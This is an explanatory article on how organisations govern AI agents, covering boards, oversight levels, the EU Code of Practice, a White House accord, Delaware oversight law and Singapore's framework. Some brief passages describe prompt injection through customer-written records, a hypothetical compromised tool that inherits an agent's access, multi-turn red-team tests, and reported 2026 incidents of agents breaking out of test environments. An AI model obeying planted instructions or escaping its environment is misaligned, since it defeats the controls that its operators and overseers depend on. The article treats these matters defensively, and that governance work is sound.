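# How organisations govern AI agents: boards, daily operations, and the roles of agents and their human supervisors

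## What governing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. Governing one means deciding what it may do on an organisation's behalf, running and checking it from day to day, and settling which people are accountable for the results. Most of the questions also arise in managing staff, such as who may authorise what, who checks the work, and who takes over when something goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that organisations have long coordinated imperfect actors and can extend their existing practices to agents. However, some of the assumptions behind those practices do not hold for agents. The threat of dismissal does not deter an agent, and an error can spread through connected systems faster than a person can intervene.

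### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a customer tells a shop that a parcel never came, a chatbot can draft a reply offering a refund, but an employee reads the draft, corrects or discards it, and makes the payment. An agent with access to the shop's systems can look up the order, check the courier's record, issue the refund and send the message, and no employee may see the decision before the customer does. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a similar distinction between tools that return single outputs on request and systems that pursue goals over time with only intermittent oversight.

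There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The most useful definition for governance is probably the one in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), in which an agent is a system where a language model decides, while the system runs, which actions to take, in what order and how many. Two runs of the same task can therefore follow different steps, so an organisation cannot approve an agent by checking its steps in advance, as it would with a payroll program. It has to limit which steps the agent can take and arrange for somebody to notice the bad ones.

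### Authority and autonomy

Authority is the set of actions that an agent is both permitted and technically able to take, such as reading records or making payments. Autonomy is how far the agent decides when and how to use that authority. An agent can easily have much of one and little of the other, though people often confuse the two.

Suppose the shop has two agents. One may issue refunds, but it must follow a fixed procedure in which it finds the order, confirms that the courier has no delivery record, checks the amount against a ceiling and pays the original card. It is still an agent because it has to interpret what the customer wrote and judge whether the case fits the procedure. The other may only read complaint records, but it is told to find out why complaints rose last month and decides for itself which records to open and when it has seen enough. The refund agent has more authority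 and less autonomy. Its mistakes cost money at once. A mistake by the records agent produces a wrong explanation that a manager might still catch, but how it reaches that explanation is much harder to predict, and if the records contain personal data, reading them can also do harm. IMDA's risk factors follow roughly this pattern, in which the scope of an agent's actions affects how severe a failure would be and its autonomy affects how likely one is.

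Terms vary between sources. IMDA also uses "action-space" for authority, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from "agency", which in its examples depends largely on the tools an agent can reach. The World Economic Forum (2025) adds that an agent's authority and autonomy are chosen by the organisation rather than fixed by the technology.

The choice of how much autonomy to permit is also separate from what the agent can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares the agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still has to ask first. Under the framework, reviewers assess the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy, and then look for a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at the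 lowest level, the organisation redesigns the application before using it.

The words "technically can" in the definition of authority matter because what an agent is permitted to do may differ from what its access allows. If the refund agent's instructions forbid it to change a customer's bank details but its login allows the change, only the model's compliance with those instructions prevents it. IMDA prefers limits in the surrounding software, which block the action whatever the model produces.

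### One decision at three levels

Take the question of whether the refund agent may pay customers without a person approving each payment.

At the strategic level, the board and top executives decide what the organisation will use agents for and how much risk it accepts. Here they might let agents move customers' money, provided that a bad week could cost no more than $20,000. They do not choose the refund agent's settings and may never hear of the agent.

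The structural level consists of the roles, committees and reporting lines that determine who decides, supervises and checks. Somebody has to turn $20,000 a week into a limit on each refund. For example, the head of customer service might propose $100 and the finance director approve it, with the risk department holding a veto. The same structure determines which team leader watches the agent on a Saturday.

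The operational level is the daily work of testing, approving, monitoring, correcting and stopping agents. Engineers build the $100 ceiling into the payment system and test the agent on old complaints. The team leader reviews any payment above the ceiling. One Saturday she notices that some customers are splitting large claims into several small ones. She can pause the agent but cannot change the ceiling, so she refers that question to the finance director. If losses approach $20,000, the question goes back to the executives who chose that figure. Without it, the finance director would have to guess how much loss was acceptable, and the team leader would not know whom to tell if nobody had defined the reporting line.

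This three-part division is one way of sorting the questions rather than a standard, and published frameworks divide them differently. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a board or governance council sets the thresholds, including the value above which someone must review an action, and officers turn them into policy. A separate external layer includes the regulators, auditors and affected people who reach the system through its records. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook from its work with the consultancy Capgemini, separates standing rules for the whole enterprise, the authorisation of an agent for one workflow, and live operation. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) starts from roles, five for people and one for an agent that mediates between other agents. The council would set the $100 ceiling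 under the first framework, whereas under the World Economic Forum's playbook the ceiling would be part of authorising a single agent.

### Roles and controls

A role definition is a written statement of a role's purpose, powers, limits, duties and reporting line. Employees commonly have one, and an agent needs one too. The World Economic Forum recommends that an agent's role definition cover what it should do, what it must not do, what acceptable performance looks like, how people will work with it, and the limits on its authority from the outset. Its playbook compares this to taking on a new employee, but notes that an agent lacks clear legal status, moral responsibility and any reputational incentive. A role definition therefore can't make an agent answerable, though it can give it tasks and limits.

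The accountable owner is the named person who answers for the agent's results. The human supervisor watches the agent's work and approves, corrects or stops it. One person can hold both roles, but in the shop the head of customer service is the owner and the team leader is the supervisor. If the team leader misses a run of bad refunds because she had 900 cases to check that day, the owner has to explain why she had so many. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the difference this way: "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it." The AAM/5C model adds a designated deputy for every human role.

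An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must wait for a person's decision before taking a certain kind of action, such as issuing any refund above $100. Escalation means passing a particular case to someone with more authority or expertise, under a rule set in advance. Both agents and people can escalate cases. The team leader, for example, may send a suspected fraud to the legal department. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends that agents stop and escalate by default when a situation is uncertain.

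*When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a person at a checkpoint has no meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the change has happened. A team leader who sees only an amount and an "approve" button cannot judge whether the payment is justified. She needs to see the order, the courier's record and the customer's earlier claims before the money leaves.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the counter-example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Separation of duties means dividing a consequential task so that no single person or agent can both start and approve it. The refund agent may prepare a $400 refund, but someone else must release it. The rule also applies to the people who work with the agent. In the AAM/5C model,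 the engineer who prepares a new set of rules for release may not authorise that release, and the auditor may not draft policy for the area being audited. Such auditing is a form of assurance, in which people independent of those who build or run the agent check that the controls work.

Automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, weakens most of these controls, and it grows when the system performs well. After three months without a bad refund, the team leader has good reason to read less carefully, so her approval may offer little protection when the first bad one arrives.

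### Four degrees of human involvement

An organisation also has to choose how often the agent waits for a person. IMDA distinguishes four degrees, here applied to the refund agent:

- **The agent proposes and the person operates.** The person reviews and approves every action, down to each lookup and each message.
- **The agent and the person collaborate.** The agent works alone between significant steps but needs approval for those, such as any payment. The person can pause it or take over at any time.
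- **The agent operates and the person approves.** The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after a failure. Refunds up to $100 go through, and larger ones wait.
- **The agent operates and the person observes.** No action waits for approval, though someone may audit the refunds afterwards.

IMDA cites Feng and colleagues for this scale, but they define five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Zheng and colleagues also have five levels, but their level numbers don't correspond to Feng and colleagues'. At Feng and colleagues' level 4, the user still signs off consequential actions, whereas at level 4 in the ExxonMobil framework nobody approves individual actions during the work, even irreversible ones. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's description of a "level 4 agent" without knowing which scale the supplier is using.

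Approving every step may be the safe choice for a handful of high-stakes actions, but the time it takes grows with volume. Reviewing 400 refunds a day at one minute each takes six hours and forty minutes. At 4,000 refunds, a reviewer working the same hours has six seconds for each. The World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints in high-volume work can become routine approvals, and suggests reserving review for actions with significant consequences. An organisation can also apply different levels of oversight to the same agent, auditing small refunds afterwards and holding large ones for approval.

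As people approve fewer of an agent's actions, more of the human control has to come before the agent starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to an agent's actions, in real time or afterwards, reaches its limits with agentic AI, but that people can still oversee it meaningfully by setting the conditions under which it acts. If that is right, a badly chosen limit on the agent is a failure of oversight even when the supervisor does everything correctly.

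### Why the order matters

Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that an agent uses to identify itself to other software and get permission to act. Once the refund agent has working credentials for the payment system, an unassigned duty is a live risk rather than just a gap in a document. A new employee without a manager would probably ask for one, whereas the agent can go on paying refunds all Sunday if nobody has the job of reading alerts that day.

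The Australian Signals Directorate uses an invented procurement agent to show how such a gap can grow. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Later an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, modifies contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted identity. The organisation lacks a regular review of permissions, and while the agent performs well, nobody has much reason to notice the omission.

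A team can experiment with an agent before every form is complete. It can try the agent on copies of old complaints, without access to the real payment system, and learn a good deal at little risk. The World Economic Forum expects employees to build their own agents in this way, and proposes formal authorisation once an agent begins to interact with enterprise systems, operate across teams or take actions with significant consequences. The refund agent reaches that point when it receives its login to the payment system. By then the shop needs to know who owns the agent, who watches it on Saturday, who stands in when that person is ill, and who can revoke the login.

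## What boards are asked to decide and oversee

The shop's top executives set its limit of $20,000 a week, and everyone below them worked from that figure. Several codes and guides now describe what boards should decide about AI and what they should check afterwards. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is probably the most explicit about who does what. It covers developers of the most advanced AI models and does not apply to companies that only use agents, but those companies can copy its division of work.

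### Four responsibilities under the EU Code

The language model inside an agent is usually a general-purpose AI model, which can be used in many different products. The chapter covers "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable of these models might cause, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to manage such risks under the law.

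Commitment 8 separates four responsibilities, which correspond closely to the "three lines" model that banks and other large companies commonly use to organise risk management. In that model, the managers who run an activity own its risks (the first line), risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them (the second line), and internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board (the third line). The Code presumes that a developer complies if it assigns the responsibilities as follows, to the extent that the risks of its models call for it:

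| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who holds it at a large developer | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or another independent body | Above the lines |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the operational managers below them | First line |
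| Support and monitoring | Helps with the risk work, checks it and carries out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
| Assurance | Tells the overseeing body whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and, where appropriate, outside auditors | Third line |

The rule that the chief risk officer may not also run research or products applies the separation of duties to executives. A head of product who has promised a launch in March has a reason to find the risks acceptable. In the shop, the head of customer service owns the refund agent, and its savings may count towards her targets, so the risk department should question her figures.

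The Code places the "management body in its supervisory function" at the top. A management body both runs a company and oversees those who run it. Some countries give these two functions to separate boards, while others give them to different people on the same board. The Code's term refers to the people who oversee, but another suitable independent body, such as a council, can also fill this role. At a smaller developer, one board member can hold it.

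The board must also check whether the people with these responsibilities get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The Code includes computing power because testing a large model takes processing time that product teams also want. But the Code specifies no amounts, so a developer could appoint a chief risk officer with two analysts and argue that this was appropriate.

Commitment 8 also covers a "healthy risk culture". Indicators of this include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report information about these risks to the authorities. These indicators can give directors information about the company that does not come from its executives.

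### Signatories and enforcement

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the Code, and other companies must show it some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Commitment 8 does not apply to every company on the list, since some make no model advanced enough to fall under it.

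The duties began in August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since enforcement started on 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for this law, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

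The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set concerned security, external testing and monitoring models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. It is still unknown whether the AI Office would ever penalise a developer for a badly designed committee, rather than for the incident that followed.

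### The White House accord

The closest American counterpart is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company controls and monitors its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

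On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed deadlines with the administration for the accord, which previously had none. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by that date, which is a weaker promise than the others.

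The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work with no settled standard to audit against. Even so, the accord commits Meta, which has stayed out of the EU Code, to a board committee and an outside auditor.

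### Guidance for other companies

A retailer or an insurer that buys its agents falls outside both texts. Its directors can turn to a growing number of guides, mostly from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. The accounting and consulting firms PwC and KPMG sell advice and assurance on AI, and the Australian law firm MinterEllison has an AI advisory team. PwC suggests that a third party might validate a company's riskiest systems, which is work PwC could do itself. The suggestion may still be sound, but agreement among such firms is weak evidence that their advice prevents incidents, and their guides contain little other evidence.

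KPMG and MinterEllison agree that the board's main decision is how much to delegate to AI agents. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) describes this as a shift from monitoring how widely a company uses AI to governing the authority it gives AI. MinterEllison's guide, *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), proposes that boards set "bright lines" around what an agent must never do alone, such as making decisions with significant legal consequences, taking actions that affect vulnerable people, or carrying out irreversible or high-value transactions above a threshold.

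An agent can cause harm without crossing any bright line. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, imagines a purchasing agent that negotiates prices so low that a critical supplier collapses. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that cuts customers' waiting times, as instructed, by cancelling unresolved requests. In both cases the goal is at fault. A board therefore needs to know what each important agent is trying to maximise as well as what it may access.

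Directors also need an inventory of the AI their company uses, because they cannot limit agents they do not know about. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) recommends that the inventory cover systems the company built, AI inside software it bought, and tools that employees use. In *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)*, an article from the University of New South Wales, Tobias, who also runs a consultancy, suggests a standing report to the board listing each agent's data access, possible actions and approver. The entries for bought software are probably the hardest to keep current, since a supplier can add an agent in an update that nobody at the company requested.

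The guides combine leading the AI programme with being accountable for each system, but a company should keep these two jobs separate. PwC wants one executive to lead the whole programme, whatever their title. Some companies, such as the bank BNY, add an AI council of senior managers. KPMG asks whether someone is accountable for supervising each system. In a company with 300 agents, the executive who leads the programme cannot answer for every refund the agents issue, so each agent still needs its own accountable owner.

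PwC suggests that the full board keep responsibility for strategy and divide the rest among existing committees, with AI risk going mainly to the audit committee. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee. Management would sort its AI uses into risk tiers by factors such as sensitive data, autonomous action and business impact, and report more to the board on the highest tier. It would also agree in advance which incidents go to the board.

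PwC's sample measures include the share of high-risk systems that passed testing and the number of significant incidents that staff escalated. The incident count is hard to interpret by itself, because zero might mean that the agents behaved well or that nobody checked for incidents.

Both KPMG and MinterEllison want proof that people can stop an agent. Evans and colleagues recommend that people be able to do this without specialised technical knowledge, that the company rehearse it like any other emergency procedure, and that the company have another way to serve customers while the agent is stopped. Even a director who doesn't understand the model can check this by asking for the date and result of the last rehearsal.

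### Turning risk appetite into a limit

Risk appetite is the amount of risk a board is willing to accept. Suppose the shop's board writes that it has a "low appetite for customer harm". That is too vague for engineers to build into a payment system, or for the team leader to tell whether the agent has breached it. The $100 ceiling on refunds does not help, because it only limits the shop's losses, and the agent is more likely to harm customers by refusing refunds they deserve.

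Once the board has named that harm, it can set a limit on how often it may happen. If the agent refuses 600 claims a week, the board might accept up to 10 wrong refusals, provided that the shop corrects each one it finds within five working days. If the board accepted none, a person would have to decide every refusal, which is slower but possible.

The board might also forbid the agent, without exception, to refuse any customer whom the shop has recorded as vulnerable. Engineers can enforce this by removing the agent's option to refuse on those accounts, so that a person decides those cases.

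The limit of 10 wrong refusals is harder to enforce, because nobody knows which refusals were wrong until someone checks. Each week, reviewers could recheck a random sample of 120 of the 600 refusals. If 10 of the 600 are wrong, the sample will contain two of them on average. The shop could suspend the agent's power to refuse whenever reviewers find four or more wrong refusals in a sample.

If the agent were exactly at the limit, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about one week in eight. If it made 30 wrong refusals a week, the rule would suspend it in about seven weeks out of eight. Lowering the trigger to three would catch problems sooner, but would also suspend an agent at the limit in about one week in three.

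The operations team now has a rule it can follow without guessing what the board meant. Four wrong refusals in the sample suspend the power, and only the head of customer service can restore it, after the risk department has seen the cases. A third suspension in one quarter is reported to the board. The directors chose the harm to limit, the number 10 and when they want to be told, and people who understand sampling and payment systems worked out the rest of the rule.

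### The directors' duty of oversight

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards' duty of oversight. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, which is called a Caremark claim after a 1996 case. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) sets out two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail to set up a reasonable reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its warnings. Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith, which is much more than carelessness.

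A later case, Stone v. Ritter (2006), made this oversight duty part of the duty of loyalty, so directors who breach it can be personally liable. Delaware companies routinely adopt charter terms that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but those terms do not cover disloyalty, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains.

The ice cream maker Blue Bell is an example of a company whose board lacked a system for overseeing safety. A listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The shareholders' complaint, as summarised in Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for regular reports on food safety, and that its minutes recorded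 no discussion of repeated positive tests.

Managers reported to the board on operations, but they decided whether to mention food safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead, without deciding that the directors were liable. JD Supra describes the court's view that such a discretionary system is not enough where compliance is "essential and mission critical". Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's minimum requirement that a board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try".

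Two shareholder lawsuits over how Boeing's directors oversaw safety had different outcomes. The first survived a motion to dismiss and ended in 2021 in one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing aircraft in January 2024, alleging that directors and officers had ignored dozens of warnings. The court dismissed that claim on 13 August 2026, holding that the board had robust reporting systems and had used its business judgement about the risks, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

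Few Caremark claims get far. A July 2025 trial involving Meta was perhaps the first of such a claim against a public company's director, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The threat to directors is still real, however. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) describes how a court refused in September 2025 to dismiss claims against Teligent's directors and officers.

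As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers disagree about what such a claim would require. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Matera argues that AI does not change the standard, only how directors show good faith. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* takes the more demanding view that the board itself must look at AI risk across the whole company, and that scattered oversight by operational teams is not enough.

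The Boeing dismissal fits Matera's view better. Akin Gump's reading is more persuasive where agents do work that the company depends on or that could injure people. A retailer's refund agent probably isn't "mission critical" in this sense, but an agent that controls a drug maker's quality checks might be.

Either way, the duty requires much less than the guides recommend. A board that asks for regular reports on a serious risk and deals with the warnings in them has probably met it, even if an agent later does great damage. Directors do not have to be AI experts, adopt a particular inventory or prevent every loss.

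The law differs in other countries. Evans and colleagues note that in Australia, directors' duties of care and diligence apply to the governance of agents. A director there should therefore not assume that good faith is enough.

### What surveys show about practice

Between December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey's AI Trust Maturity Survey collected responses from people at about 500 organisations who had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports an average maturity score of 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. The previous round used a scale of 0 to 4, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. Only about a third of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, in governance or in controls for agents.

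Organisations that had assigned clear ownership of responsible AI, for instance to a dedicated governance role or to internal audit, averaged 2.6 on the four-point scale, while those with no clearly accountable function averaged 1.8. The gap is large, but it doesn't show that naming an owner improves an organisation's other practices. A company that takes AI risk seriously is likely to name an owner and take many other measures as well. The score also covers governance, so clear ownership may raise it directly. The scores are based on what organisations reported about their own practices, and don't measure how often their agents went wrong.

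About 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. This is probably an underestimate, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and was willing to report. Of the respondents who had experienced an incident, almost 60% rated their organisation's response as satisfactory or worse.

Large-scale use of agents was still limited a few months later. A separate McKinsey survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Many boards therefore still have time to set limits before agents spread through their companies.

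In PwC's survey of directors, only 18% rated the AI information they received as good or excellent for measures linking AI's results and risks to business performance, compared with 25% for investments and returns and 31% for workforce readiness. PwC quotes these figures ahead of the full survey and does not say how many directors answered, so small differences between them may mean little. In the same survey, 71% named AI as the board capability that most needed strengthening.

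### Whether boards can oversee agents at all

If most directors think their boards know too little about AI, and fewer than one in five get good information about its results and risks, a board committee may do little more than sign off on decisions. Boards also have little time. Tobias gives the invented example of a chair with 340 pages of board papers and nine minutes to decide whether an agent keeps its access to the customer database. Tobias also cites the head of Australia's corporate regulator, who said that compliance had grown from 24% to 55% of board time over a decade.

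Evans and colleagues argue that boards do not need to master the mechanics of agents, and the shop's board did not need to. To settle on 10 wrong refusals a week, its directors had to understand customers and the consequences of mistakes. Boards already make similar decisions about factories and medicines that few directors could explain. Directors do need to know enough to notice an evasive answer, and they need someone independent of management to ask when they suspect one. The Code's assurance role exists for this purpose.

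Missing information is a more serious problem because the company itself may not have it. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. These companies are among the most technically capable in the world. Matera adds that AI systems increasingly determine which risks people inside a company see, so a board's reports may depend on the technology it is trying to oversee.

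A committee cannot review what nobody recorded, but it can treat the lack of a record as a reason to withhold authority from an agent. Sharma suggests that boards pick one high-stakes decision by an agent and have management defend it as if in court, tracing it back to the agent's objectives and to what people intended. If management cannot do so, Sharma would not let the system operate. That may be too strict for an agent that sorts internal documents, but it seems right for one that moves customers' money. Directors can apply the test without knowing how the model works. It takes an hour or two of a meeting, so they can only do it for a few agents a year and must rely on auditors for the rest.

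## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* gives more operational detail than the boardroom guides. It covers the process from choosing an agent's task to using the agent daily, and applies to organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced version 1.0 in Davos on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5, which IMDA published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds 14 cases from businesses and public bodies.

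Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. A shop that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but must still answer for a wrong refund under ordinary law. Members of Parliament have asked when the guidance might become binding. MDDI (2026) replied in May that it would keep monitoring how each sector uses agents, but did not say what would lead it to make the guidance binding. By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, such as independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*.

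### Judging impact and likelihood

Under the framework, an organisation first considers whether a task is suitable for an agent. IMDA treats risk as a combination of the impact of a failure and its likelihood, and lists factors for each. The table applies these factors to the shop's refund agent and to the agent that reads complaint records, assuming the shop built the first and bought the second.

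| Factor | Affects | Refund agent | Records agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Impact | Low, because it pays out money | Higher, because a manager reads its findings |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Orders, addresses, earlier claims | Complaints that may hold personal details |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can pay and send messages | Can only read |
| Reversibility | Impact | Payments and messages are hard to take back | Changes nothing |
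| External systems | Both | Consults the courier's records | None |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a fixed procedure | Chooses its own steps |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Moderate | High |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | No | Yes, so the shop sees less of how it works |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | One agent | One agent |

External systems add risk in two ways: an agent can leak data to them or overload them, and outsiders can use them to attack the agent. A common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. IMDA contrasts an internal knowledge base, kept by trusted staff, with the open web. The shop's complaint records fit neither description because they sit on an internal system but were written by customers, and a hostile customer could plant instructions in them. Asking only whether the agent has external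 access would miss this risk, but IMDA also recommends tracing how untrusted data moves through the whole system, which should catch it.

The framework has no scores, weights or cut-off, so two careful companies could both apply it correctly to the same agent and reach opposite conclusions. This is hard to avoid in guidance meant for both banks and florists, but it means that customers and auditors learn little about how much risk a company accepted from knowing that it followed the framework.

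### Limits on tools, autonomy and area of impact

Once a company has chosen a task, IMDA recommends limiting the agent in three ways. The company gives the agent only the tools and data the task requires (least privilege). It restricts the agent's autonomy by having the agent follow a set procedure where one exists. It also limits how far damage can spread by preparing a way to take the agent offline and running risky work in an isolated environment. For the refund agent, these limits might be a login that cannot change bank details, the fixed refund procedure, and an automatic stop when the week's refunds reach a set total.

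Companies apply these limits very differently. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a client's wealth came from. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people validate the result. Stability Solutions, by contrast, runs 26 internal agents and designs the system to access as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. This is hard to reconcile with least privilege, but IMDA publishes the case without comment. The company added controls for its first agent that talks to outsiders, including having employees vet messages before the agent receives them.

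### Identity and delegated permissions

If five agents share one login, nobody can tell from the records which one issued a bad refund. IMDA therefore recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and that a central system issue and track all these identities. The records should also show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

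In version 1.5, IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to an accountable party, which can be a person, a department or a supervising agent. In version 1.0, it wrote only that an identity "may need to be tied" to one. A company that chooses a department or another agent still has to name a person responsible for it. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament in November, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, is developing a register of public agencies' agents and the officers responsible for them. The government has not decided whether the country needs a national register.

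IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Suppose the shop's team leader can release refunds of up to $500 and cannot open payroll files. She may let an agent release refunds up to that amount, but she cannot let it release a $600 refund or open payroll files. Without this rule, anyone blocked from a system could use an agent to get in. An agent's permissions should also expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on.

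Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses a strict version of this for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow.

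The rule applies only to permissions that a user grants to an agent. A company may also give an agent permissions for its role, and these can be wider than those of the person using it. A junior clerk who asks such an agent for last quarter's revenue may therefore get the figure without being authorised to see it. The consultancy Knovel tested for this problem at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Its testers logged in to seven accounts and tried to get information from four areas of the business, leading up to forbidden questions over several turns, such as a question about a hotel's revenue from a user restricted to property data. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. A company that adopts the permission rule also needs this kind of test.

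### Who supervises the agent each day

The framework divides duties among four groups. IMDA offers this as an illustration that companies can adapt:

- **Key decision makers**, such as directors and department heads, set the goals for agents, the permitted uses, the limits on data and the process for escalation.
- **Product teams** design, build and test the agent, monitor it after launch and teach people to use it.
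- **Cybersecurity teams** set baseline protections and regularly attack the system themselves to find weaknesses.
- **Users**, meaning people who use the agent's output in their work, complete their training, follow the usage policies and report faults.

The shop's team leader is hard to assign to any of the framework's groups. She is not a decision maker, and she did not build the agent. Product teams monitor it after launch, but an engineer who sees that the payment system is working normally cannot tell whether a customer deserved the refund. The remaining group is users, and elsewhere in the framework IMDA counts people who oversee agents as users and recommends training them for that role. This works for a coding agent, because the developer who asked for the code also reviews it. The approach suits the refund agent badly because its users are customers and no employee needs its output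 to do a job, so using it does not make anyone its supervisor.

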